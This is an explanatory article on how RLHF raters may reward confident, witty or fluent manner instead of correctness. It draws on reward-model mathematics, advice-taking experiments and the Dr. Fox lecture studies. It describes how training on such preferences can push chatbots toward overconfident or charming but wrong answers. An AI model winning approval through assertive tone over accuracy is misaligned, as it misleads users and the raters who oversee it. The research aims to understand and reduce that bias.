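# Confidence, humor and charisma in human feedback: rewarding manner instead of correctness

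## What makes a signal in human feedback fail to track the truth?

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train the model further to answer questions usefully. For many questions, nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones, so developers show people answers, record which ones they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more like those. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

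A rater (a person who scores or compares answers) reacts to an answer's correctness and also to its manner, such as how confident it sounds, how smoothly it reads and whether it contains a good joke. The rater's judgment combines these reactions but doesn't record how much each one contributed. How well that judgment tracks the truth depends on how much weight the rater gives to manner and how closely manner correlates with correctness in the answers being judged.

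### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train a text-predicting model on example conversations until it reliably answers questions instead of continuing the text. Next they collect records of which answer raters chose (preference data) and use them to train a reward model, a second language model that rates an answer's quality with a single number. Finally, the model being trained (the policy) generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

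Preference data come in several forms. A rater may use a five-point scale, from a strong preference for answer A to a strong preference for answer B, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie, but the developers still kept only which answer won. Many chatbots also collect votes or a thumbs up or down from ordinary users.

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

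P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another. In training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below. Minimizing the total penalty yields the scores that best predict what raters chose.

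This formula has no term for correctness. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. If raters prefer a certain manner, the scores reflect that preference as well as their judgment of the facts, and optimization can then exaggerate it. In some subjects, such as mathematics, developers can avoid this problem by automatically pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or by rewarding the policy directly for answers that pass a check. Human opinion matters most in subjects where no such check exists.

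### Manner as a cue

A cue is any observable feature of an answer that a rater may use to judge its quality. Assertiveness is how certain and authoritative an answer sounds, regardless of how likely it is to be right. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied assertiveness by instructing models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in one version and cautiously in another. Raters could not see these instructions. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9", which sounds certain but is false.

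Fluency is how easily a person can take in text or speech, and psychologists use the word for the feeling of that ease. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes how easy something is to perceive, which clear type helps with, from how easy it is to understand. Chatbot answers on the same screen usually share the same type, so they differ in fluency mostly because of their wording and structure.

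Charisma is harder to define. Broadly, it is the power to win attention, liking and agreement through manner of expression. In *Charisma*, Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016) object to defining it by its effects. They propose "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling", a definition that allows a speaker to be charismatic without influencing anyone. Everyday usage is looser and overlaps with assertiveness. In the Twitter posts that *The concept that went viral* analyzes, the words associated with charisma include "confidence" and "arrogance" as well as "intellect". A rater who rewards charisma may therefore be rewarding a confident tone.

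Humor, as a cue, is wording that amuses or is meant to amuse. Both humor and charisma are easy to overlook in research on feedback. Hosking and colleagues varied only assertiveness and the complexity of the language. Zhou and colleagues tested twelve kinds of bias, but neither humor nor charisma was among them.

### Cue validity and cue use

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model describes how people judge something they cannot observe directly. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers from cues such as the number of floors and the apparent height of nearby buildings. A cue's validity is how strongly it is associated with the true height, and its use is how much weight the tourist gives it. The tourist's achievement is the correlation between the guesses and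 the true heights.

Raters cannot directly see whether an answer is correct, so they have to judge it from cues, which include its tone, length and readability. Researchers can measure a cue's validity, or how well it tracks correctness, by checking the answers against the truth. They can measure its use, or how much it affects ratings, by seeing how ratings move when the cue changes. A study needs both measurements to show that raters are making a mistake.

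Later researchers turned the model into an equation. Leaving out a term that is usually small, achievement is the product of three numbers:

achievement = G × R_e × R_i

Here R_e is how well all the cues together predict the fact, R_i is how consistently the judge applies a set of weights, and G is how closely those weights match the ones that predict best. If R_e is 0.6, R_i is 0.8 and G is 0.5, achievement is 0.24. A judge with perfect weights and perfect consistency would still reach only 0.6.

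Poor judgment can come from a lack of valid cues or from misuse of valid ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies this distinction to both people and language models. The cause can't be identified from the result alone. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) covers 31 studies, including one in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. Their judgments correlated −.001 with how long the patients lived. Either the slides held almost no information about survival, or the pathologists misread it.

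The tourist in Manhattan has a guide who gives the true height after every guess, but raters mostly get no such correction. Scholten and colleagues report that people new to a task tend to follow whichever cues stand out, and give more weight to the valid cues as they see outcomes. Someone who picks between two chatbot answers and moves on may never learn which was right. Raters can notice a confident tone from the first sentence, but they may have to look something up to find a factual error.

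Hosking and colleagues expected raters to take shortcuts for this reason, and part of their data is consistent with this. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group marked specific errors in the same outputs. Refusals to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors had a much lower weight. The people marking errors also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on an index where 1 is full agreement) than about refusals (0.94). The outputs were summaries, product descriptions and similar texts from 2023 models, so the exact weights may not apply to current chatbots.

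### Three ways a cue can mislead

Some cues have no connection with correctness but can still affect people's judgments. *Processing of veracity cues* recounts an experiment on fluency by Reber and Schwarz, in which people read true and false statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. They judged the ones in black, which were easy to read, true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the ones in yellow at chance level. Similarly, according to research that Laubrock cites, people who try to tell human writing from AI writing take first-person pronouns as a sign of a human author, which is plausible but wrong.

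Other cues carry some information, but raters give them too much weight. Suppose, for example, that raters see 100 confident answers and 100 hedged ones, and approve or reject each.

| Invented case | Confident answers: right / approved | Hedged answers: right / approved | Gap in correctness | Gap in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is uninformative | 60 / 80 | 60 / 55 | 0 | 25 |
| Confidence is informative but overweighted | 70 / 85 | 50 / 45 | 20 | 40 |

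In the top row, confidence has no validity, because 60 answers of each kind are right, but raters' use of it creates a 25-percentage-point gap in approval. They approve at least 20 wrong confident answers and reject at least five right hedged ones. In the bottom row, confident answers are right more often, so a rater who had only tone to go on would do well to favor them. But raters who approved every right answer and no others would produce a gap of 20 points, whereas these raters produce a gap of 40 and approve at least 15 wrong confident answers.

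The Bradley-Terry formula converts such habits into reward. If a rater compares a confident answer with a hedged one, both drawn at random, he or she picks the one that earns approval and tosses a coin when both or neither do. With the numbers in the top row, the confident answer wins 62.5% of the time. A reward model that could detect only tone would learn to give confidence a bonus of 0.51 points, even though confidence has no bearing on correctness in that row. With the numbers in the bottom row, the confident answer wins 70% of the time and the bonus is 0.85, about twice the 0.41 that would result if raters approved all the correct answers and no others.

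A cue can also be informative for years and then stop being informative. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) summarizes signaling theory from economics, which holds that a signal is credible to the extent that it is costly to send or hard to fake. Charisma among people seems to meet that condition at least in part. Antonakis and colleagues left open whether charisma goes with ability, but *Charisma is a costly signal* (Akstinaite, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) later found that it goes with intelligence. In an experiment with 1,998 people, each additional standard deviation of intelligence was associated with 7.89% more charismatic signaling, and the paper reports similar links among 134 public service leaders and 41 US presidents. Listeners therefore have some reason to take vivid, well-made speech as a sign of a capable speaker, but a language model can easily produce the same metaphors whether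 or not the content is sound.

The best evidence of a written cue losing its value comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines an online labor platform before and after language models became available. Before, applicants who put in more effort sent stronger signals. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, signals were stronger on average than before, but more effort went with weaker signals, which is a change in cue validity. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measures something closer to cue use. After an AI tool for cover letters arrived, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 52%. Employers turned to work histories instead, and experienced employers changed more.

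Readers do not always adjust like this. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of generative AI. Raters of chatbot answers also face a problem that employers do not, because their own approval determines which manner the model learns in training. In the bottom row of the invented table, training makes the model state all 200 answers confidently but teaches it nothing new, so the number of right answers stays at 120. If raters still approve 85% of confident answers, approvals rise from 130 to 170. Confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, because the model states every answer confidently.

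### Liking an answer and believing it

A rater who picks the funnier of two answers has not necessarily made a mistake. Lambert compares a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish with a question about who is president of the United States. Only the question has a right answer. For the poem, a preference for wit is the kind of information developers want from feedback. Even on a factual question, a rater may reasonably prefer the more entertaining of two correct answers.

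A joke can mislead a rater if it makes the answer seem more likely to be true, and not just more enjoyable. The same feature can affect both liking and belief. *Make It Short and Easy* cites experiments in which fluency, or mental ease, made people like things more, and others in which it made trivia statements seem truer. To find out whether humor affects belief, a researcher would keep the facts of an answer fixed, add or remove the wit, and ask raters how likely the answer is to be correct. Asking them only which answer is better would not settle the question, because they could choose the funnier one out of either enjoyment or misplaced trust.

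Zhou and colleagues, writing about language models that grade answers, distinguish judgment bias from judgment error. They divide the influences on a verdict into qualities that matter for the task, attributes of the answer that do not, and the surrounding context. A verdict shows judgment bias if it shifts systematically when only the irrelevant attributes or the context change. A judge who misses a mistake for lack of knowledge commits a judgment error. The distinction also applies to people, with two complications. Whether wit is irrelevant depends on the request, since it is part of the task in a comic poem but not in a question about a drug dose. And a rater who cannot check the facts has more reason to rely on tone, so error and bias may occur together.

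Even a legitimate preference for wit can lead a reward model to favor wrong answers, because the model combines wit and correctness into a single score. Suppose it gives 0.8 points for wit and 0.6 for correctness. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it then predicts that a witty wrong answer will beat a plain right one 55% of the time, even if no rater ever believed a claim because it was funny.

Asking raters to judge factual correctness separately should help keep their liking for an answer from affecting whether they believe it, but it may not prevent this completely. Hosking and colleagues mixed in some answers written for a different prompt. Annotators marked these down for relevance, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a quick overall impression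 that influences how they judge each kind of error. If so, a rater put in a good mood by a joke might find fewer mistakes in the answer, though the experiment did not test humor.

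## Do people trust confident advisers too much?

A rater reading a chatbot's answer is much like someone taking advice from a stranger. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such advice for decades, and their experiments are a large part of the reason to expect raters to reward assertiveness. Typically, advisers state how sure they are, in a number or a short phrase, while the experimenters control whether the advice is right.

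### Measuring an adviser's influence

The usual method is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the judge) answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and may then revise his or her own. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, give the standard measure of the adviser's influence, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

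Suppose a participant guesses that someone weighs 150 pounds, hears the adviser say 170, and settles on 165. The participant moved 15 of the 20 pounds toward the adviser's estimate, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the participant adopted it fully. Without the first guess, an experimenter could not tell someone who followed the adviser from someone who already agreed. Many experiments also ask participants to rate the adviser, and these ratings do not always match how much the advice changed their answers.

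Haran and Weisel note that people generally rely too much on their own opinions and use advice less than they should. Trusting confident advisers too much therefore means giving their confidence more weight than its link with accuracy justifies, not simply following them often.

### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the advisers always leaned the same way, but the overconfident one went 15 percentage points further, for example giving a stock an 80%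 chance of rising when the other gave it 65%. Both leaned the right way on 18 of the 24 stocks.

Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Students also thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence affected how many correct predictions they thought he had made. Price and Stone explain this with a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

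The students may instead have used a misleading way of scoring the advisers. Suppose the moderate adviser gives every stock a 75% chance of rising, the overconfident one says 90%, and 18 of the 24 rise. The overconfident adviser is closer to the outcome 18 times. But if each forecast earns a penalty equal to its squared distance from the outcome, the overconfident adviser's average penalty is 0.21 and the moderate one's is 0.19, because the overconfident adviser's six misses are penalized more heavily. A student who counted how often each adviser was closer would choose the worse forecaster without assuming anything about how confidence relates to knowledge. Price and Stone considered a related explanation, that the bolder judgments were easier to tell apart. But the students also miscounted correct predictions, which fits the confidence heuristic better, since both advisers picked the same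 direction every time.

### When a confident person turns out to be wrong

In research on witnesses, however, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that a mistake hurts a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure one's. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt, unless the witness had made an error about when a thief left a room, in which case they found the confident witness less credible. In the second, 103 people read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They believed the confident witness until they learned that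 both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, and then they favored the uncertain one.

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) conclude that people assume confidence is a valid cue only until they have evidence about a person's calibration. After that, they consider whether the person was confident when right and unsure when wrong. This calibration hypothesis makes the same prediction as the confidence heuristic when people know nothing about an adviser's record, but a different one when they have seen the adviser make mistakes. Using such evidence may take some mental maturity. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that adults trusted poorly calibrated informants less but five- and six-year-olds did not, although the children did pay attention to confidence and to accuracy.

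But people sometimes still prefer a confident person after learning that the person performed poorly. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a paid task that involved reading emotions from faces. Some read statements in which one candidate claimed to have done better than the vast majority in a practice round and the other expected to be below average. Others watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds, one with an expansive posture and a confident voice and the other hunched and timid. At first, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident candidate. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of the readers chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of the viewers still chose the confident one.

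Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. People can easily check a written boast about a score against the score itself, but a loud voice isn't tied to any particular claim. In a later experiment in the series, confident body language also hurt the person using it when it was clearly attached to a claim that could turn out false.

### What happens when checking is hard

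Sah and colleagues studied when people rely on an adviser's confidence and when they rely on calibration. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from photographs of the head and shoulders. Participants assigned probabilities to ten-pound ranges, read the best guess of an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and then revised their estimates. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes.

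Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. The confident ones were on average 95% sure of their answers and the cautious ones 30% sure. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers always named the right band and inaccurate ones always missed by two to four bands. Participants saw the true weight after each photograph. For the last five, every adviser gave correct advice without saying how confident they were, and participants got no feedback.

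Participants then rated their adviser on six qualities, including competence and reliability, which Sah and colleagues averaged into a credibility score. Confident advisers scored higher than cautious ones when they were accurate (4.00 versus 3.67) but lower when they were inaccurate (2.23 versus 2.84). The weight of advice depended only on accuracy, and was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones.

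The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied how easily participants could learn whether the adviser was right. One group found out after every photograph, one never did, and one could pay to find out.

| Feedback | Credibility: confident / cautious | Credibility: accurate / inaccurate | Weight of advice: confident / cautious | Weight of advice: accurate / inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
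| Free | 3.40 / 3.62 (n.s.) | 4.34 / 2.69 | 0.72 / 0.63 (n.s.) | 0.82 / 0.53 |
| None | 3.54 / 3.20 | 3.34 / 3.40 (n.s.) | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.79 (n.s.) |
| For a fee | n.s. | 3.35 / 3.06 | 0.77 / 0.54 | n.s. |

(Here "n.s." marks a difference that was not statistically significant.)

With free feedback, participants again gave the confident and inaccurate adviser the lowest rating, 2.39. With no feedback, confidence affected both the ratings and the estimates, and accuracy affected neither. Even then, participants were more cautious in their ratings than in their behavior. They gave the confident and accurate adviser 3.54 when they could not see the results, compared with 4.41 when they could, but they moved their estimates toward that adviser's advice about equally in both cases (0.89 and 0.84).

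In the third group, feedback on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, and a participant could win at most two tickets per photograph. People bought feedback about 22% of the time. Of those with a cautious adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. The confident adviser had about twice the influence of the cautious one among people who never bought feedback (0.83 against 0.42), but confidence made no difference among buyers. This doesn't prove that checking removes the effect, because participants chose whether to buy, and those who did may have been more skeptical from the start.

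Some of the reluctance to pay was probably sensible. The feedback arrived only after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. Someone who believes confident advisers are usually right also has less reason to check them.

These results don't explain why Price and Stone's students, who also saw how the advisers performed, still preferred the overconfident one. Sah and colleagues point out that the students made no predictions of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention. The two advisers were also equally accurate and only 15 points apart in confidence, while the gap in the weight-guessing studies was about 65 points. Mild overconfidence may go unnoticed, because an adviser who is wrong somewhat more often than their stated confidence implies is much harder to catch than one who is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row.

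### When confidence deserves weight

Following the more confident person is often reasonable. In the no-feedback condition, the experimenters had deliberately broken the usual link between confidence and accuracy, and participants had no way to find out. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, note that in many perceptual tasks people are right more often when they feel surer. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, summarize an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues (2010) in which partners in a perceptual task talked freely and weighted their judgments by how confident each was. Their joint decisions were generally better than their individual ones.

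Stanciu and Fiser illustrate the logic with two classmates, Anna and Emma. Anna says she is 90% sure she can solve an equation, and Emma says 70%. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the two classmates make their errors independently, and they disagree. If both percentages are honest and well calibrated, the chance that Anna is the one who is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

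But suppose that, judging by past tests, Anna overrates herself and Emma underrates herself, so their true chances are about 60% and 80%. The same formula gives Anna only a 27% chance of being right. The shortcut that worked with honest, self-aware speakers now picks the wrong person most of the time.

Researchers disagree about how closely real advisers resemble the first case. Haran and Weisel describe the relation between confidence and accuracy as "weak to nonexistent", though they cite Pulford and colleagues (2018) and Price and Stone for the finding that people infer accuracy from confidence. Pescetelli and Yeung make a more favorable claim, but it is about one person's answers to different questions. Both claims could be true if people can tell which of their own answers are less reliable but differ in how confidently they express themselves. Confidence would then be a better guide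 to which of one adviser's answers to believe than to which adviser to believe.

People could correct for such differences if they learned each adviser's habits. Stanciu and Fiser tested this with 60 people, who watched two fictional players say which of two images showed a certain alien and how sure they were. Participants saw the right answer in each of 120 rounds. They then placed 60 bets on images they could not see, using only the two players' conflicting answers. In the main tests, the players were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other was either underconfident or overconfident.

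Participants slightly favored the calibrated player, who usually sounded surer, when they should have followed the underconfident player even if that player was up to 15 points less sure. When one player was overconfident, participants on average took both players' confidence at face value, although individuals varied widely. They adjusted by roughly the right amount when one player was more accurate and the two were equally confident, so they had understood the task. They could learn that a player was often wrong, but could not use what they had seen of that player's tendency to exaggerate. They also based their own confidence almost entirely on the player they followed, ignoring how sure the other player had been of the opposite answer.

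### Advisers who compete

The defense of the heuristic also assumes that speakers have no reason to exaggerate, but advisers who want customers do. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which participants sold advice, and overconfidence helped them sell. Sellers were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer. Competing for customers made them more overconfident, including when the sellers differed in quality.

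Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a similar process in politics as an "arms race", in which candidates try to show more confidence than their rivals. An adviser who admits doubt loses customers or votes to one who does not, regardless of which one knows more. Chatbot answers compete in a similar way when a rater compares them, and training on the winners can make a chatbot sound more confident even if no one intends to exaggerate.

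### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

People do not dislike every way an adviser can express uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants judged confident advisers more favorably than ones who said they were "not sure". But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick the adviser whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, which is that participants disliked it when a seemingly confident adviser added "probably".

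In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people numerical forecasts with or without a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. In all but one study, people were more likely to use the adviser's forecast instead of their own when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always significant.

These findings are hard to reconcile fully with Price and Stone's, since both of their advisers gave probabilities and students preferred the one whose probabilities were more extreme. People may accept that the world is uncertain but still want an adviser who seems to understand it well. If so, experiments that compare "assertive" with "cautious" chatbot answers could get different results depending on the kind of caution, for example whether the cautious answer gives a 70% chance with reasons or opens with an apology for not being certain.

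Whether confidence makes an adviser seem expert also depends on who is judging. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters were more expert. The difference disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome was close to certain. Advisers could also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence was lower.

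Thoughtful raters may also trust confident advisers too much. In Price and Stone's third experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard were, if anything, more drawn to the overconfident adviser. People can evidently enjoy thinking hard without distrusting their first impressions. And many questions to chatbots have settled answers, so even a reflective rater may see no reason to suspect a confident reply.

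### Which condition is a rater in?

Raters differ in how easily they can find out whether an answer is correct. A programmer who can run the code in an answer gets feedback with almost no effort. A paid rater who can search the web has to spend time to get it, and a casual user who votes and moves on often gets none. The weight-guessing studies suggest that assertiveness should have little effect on the programmer's verdict and a larger effect on the casual user's.

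It is less clear whether paid raters trust confident answers too much. When feedback cost a ticket, confidence changed people's estimates but had no significant effect on their credibility ratings, and a rater's verdict is more like a rating. Raters can also use what they look up right away, so checking is more useful to them than it was in that experiment. But most raters, like Price and Stone's students, don't write their own answer first. And raters who don't know which model wrote which answer can't track a model's mistakes, so they lack the evidence that made the confident witnesses less credible.

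A rater's own knowledge can partly replace feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 volunteers judge which of two boxes held more dots, with advice from recorded voices that said either "I'm sure" or "I think". Half of the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half never learned. Both groups came to value the more accurate and better calibrated advisers. The likely method is to trust advisers who agree with you, above all when you are sure. If you are right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and your errors are independent, you will agree with probability

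ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of the questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. That 12-point gap is much smaller than the 30-point gap in the advisers' accuracy. Someone who is only guessing will agree with every adviser 50% of the time, so they can't use agreement to judge who is reliable. Pescetelli and Yeung also predicted and found that judgments become distorted when people and their advisers make the same mistakes. A rater who shares a popular misconception with a chatbot will see its confident error as a sign of reliability.

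A written answer can sound confident without stating how sure it is, simply by leaving out hedges, much as the confident candidates on video conveyed confidence through posture and voice. Tenney and colleagues did not test written text, but if it works the same way, raters may not penalize an answer for its confident tone even when they discover a mistake.

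## Do humor, charisma and smooth delivery make content seem better?

Listeners respond to a speaker's jokes, warmth, energy and smooth delivery as well as to confidence. These qualities could make people enjoy a talk more, believe more of it, or act on its advice. The best-known study of the subject measured something close to enjoyment, but people have often cited it as evidence about belief.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

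In 1970 a group of American university teachers on a training course heard a one-hour lecture, "Mathematical game theory as applied to physician education", followed by half an hour of discussion. The organizers introduced the speaker as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on the mathematics of human behavior, but he was an actor. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, who published the study in 1973, had filled a popular article on game theory with ambiguities, invented terms, faulty reasoning and contradictions. The actor added lively gestures, random jokes and references to unrelated subjects. The experimenters also filmed the lecture and showed the film to two more groups, according to *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of 40 years of research on the lecture. The three audiences had 11, 11 and 33 members, according to the forum thread *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, which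 is about the original paper.

Dr. Fox's audiences liked him. An article in the magazine *Significance* reports that all the listeners at the first lecture said he had stimulated their thinking, 90% said he had organized his material well, and 90% said he had presented it in an interesting way. Naftulin and colleagues concluded that he had seduced his listeners into the illusion of having learned something.

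But the questionnaire covered whether he seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and presented his material in an interesting way, not whether listeners had learned anything or understood him. A listener could honestly answer yes to all of these questions after an entertaining talk that made no sense. Some written comments suggest that people were lost, including one that called the lecture "Too intellectual a presentation". The study also had no control group, so it could not separate the effect of the actor's delivery from that of his impressive introduction or of people's tendency to say yes on questionnaires.

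### Varying delivery and content separately

Ware and Williams then ran a proper experiment, *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974). They filmed the same actor giving six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory. The lecture covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, with filler in place of the missing ones, and the actor delivered each amount of content once in a lively style and once in a flat style. Nobody introduced him. Each of the 207 students watched one version, rated it on 18 items and took a 26-question multiple-choice test. In 1975 they published what appear to be the same data in a better-known article.

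| Delivery | Points covered | Mean rating | Mean test score (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Lively delivery raised the rating by 17.5 points, averaged over the three levels of content. Increasing the content from 4 substantive points to 26 raised the rating by only 9.2, averaged over the two delivery styles. The lively lecture with 4 substantive points scored slightly higher than the flat lecture with 26, but the difference was not significant.

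Lively delivery also made the ratings less informative. Students who saw the flat lectures rated the fullest one 14.3 points above the emptiest. Among those who saw the lively lectures, the gap was only 4.1 points and not statistically significant, even though they too learned more from fuller lectures. So an engaging manner can both raise ratings and hide differences in quality that people would otherwise notice.

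Students also scored 2.4 points higher on the test after a lively lecture, which partly justifies their preference for the lively lecturer. The difference between the lectures with the most and least content was about the same (2.1 points). But the extra points may not all reflect learning. If each question had four options, a student who learned all four points in the lecture with the least content and guessed the other 22 answers would average 4 + 22/4 = 9.5. Students who saw the lively version of that lecture did average 9.5, which would require nearly perfect learning unless they already knew some of the answers. Ware and Williams suggest that a lively lecturer may make students try harder on the test.

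Later experiments, which Strømsø reviews, support this explanation. When Williams and Ware (1976) paid students for correct answers, the lecturer's liveliness no longer affected test scores, but students still rated the lively lecturer highly regardless of what he covered. Perry, Abrami and Leventhal (1979) made the setting more realistic by using a real professor, reading material and a second test a week later. They found that style affected ratings in only one of four groups.

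What the ratings measure also matters. Marsh and Ware (1982) reanalyzed the early data and found that the questionnaire covered at least five separate qualities. The actor's liveliness mainly affected ratings of his enthusiasm, which is reasonable, while the amount of content affected ratings of his knowledge. But Meier and Feldhusen (1979) also asked about several qualities and found that a lively style raised ratings of all of them, while content affected only ratings of how well the speaker explained things. A meta-analysis of 12 such studies by Abrami, Leventhal and Perry (1982) concluded that expressiveness has a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, and that the reverse holds for content.

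### Did the audience think it had learned anything?

Four decades after the original study, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the same film to students. They tried to eliminate the favorable ratings, as Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*. They replaced yes-or-no answers with six-point scales, reversed the wording of questions, cut the introduction that called Dr. Fox an expert, and warned students about the tendency to agree with any statement. The ratings stayed favorable.

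When Peer and Babad asked the students whether they had learned anything, most said no. Kurtz writes that almost all said no, but Strømsø looked more closely at the results and found that about 30% thought they had learned something. Students who had studied game theory told the researchers that they found the speaker engaging but the content meaningless. So most of the audience liked the lecture without believing it had taught them anything, though a substantial minority may have been fooled.

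This suggests that raters who give an entertaining answer a high overall score might still judge its substance sensibly when asked about it directly. But Dr. Fox's lecture was nonsense throughout, so listeners could notice that they weren't following it. A chatbot's answer with one wrong date is easy to follow, and a reader who believes the date can truthfully say that the answer told them something new. None of these studies tested whether a lively speaker makes people believe a specific false claim.

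### Fluent and halting lectures

In a 2013 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, students watched one of two videos of an instructor giving the same lecture. In the fluent version, she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke clearly and confidently, while in the other she hunched over a podium, stared at her notes and paused awkwardly. According to *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students’ Online Learning* (Witherby and Carpenter, 2022), students who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more and rated the instructor as more effective, but they did no better on the test.

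The same pattern has appeared with longer lectures, other topics and other instructors, though Witherby and Carpenter note one exception. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) reported the pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Similarly, Sanchez and Khan (2016) found that students learned equally well from a native English speaker and a speaker with a foreign accent, but rated the native speaker as the better teacher.

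Witherby and Carpenter expected online lectures to be different, because a student at home can easily stop paying attention to a halting speaker and so learn less. In their first experiment, 112 students used their own computers to watch a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, which deals with telling real signals from noise. The instructor read the same script over the same slides in both versions, but in the halting one she often said "um" and stumbled over some words. The students predicted their test scores, rated the instructor and answered 20 questions. The halting delivery lowered their ratings of the instructor and their predicted scores but did not affect their actual scores. In a second experiment, poor picture quality had no effect on any of these measures. Perhaps students blame a blurry picture on the technology but take stumbling speech as information about the teacher.

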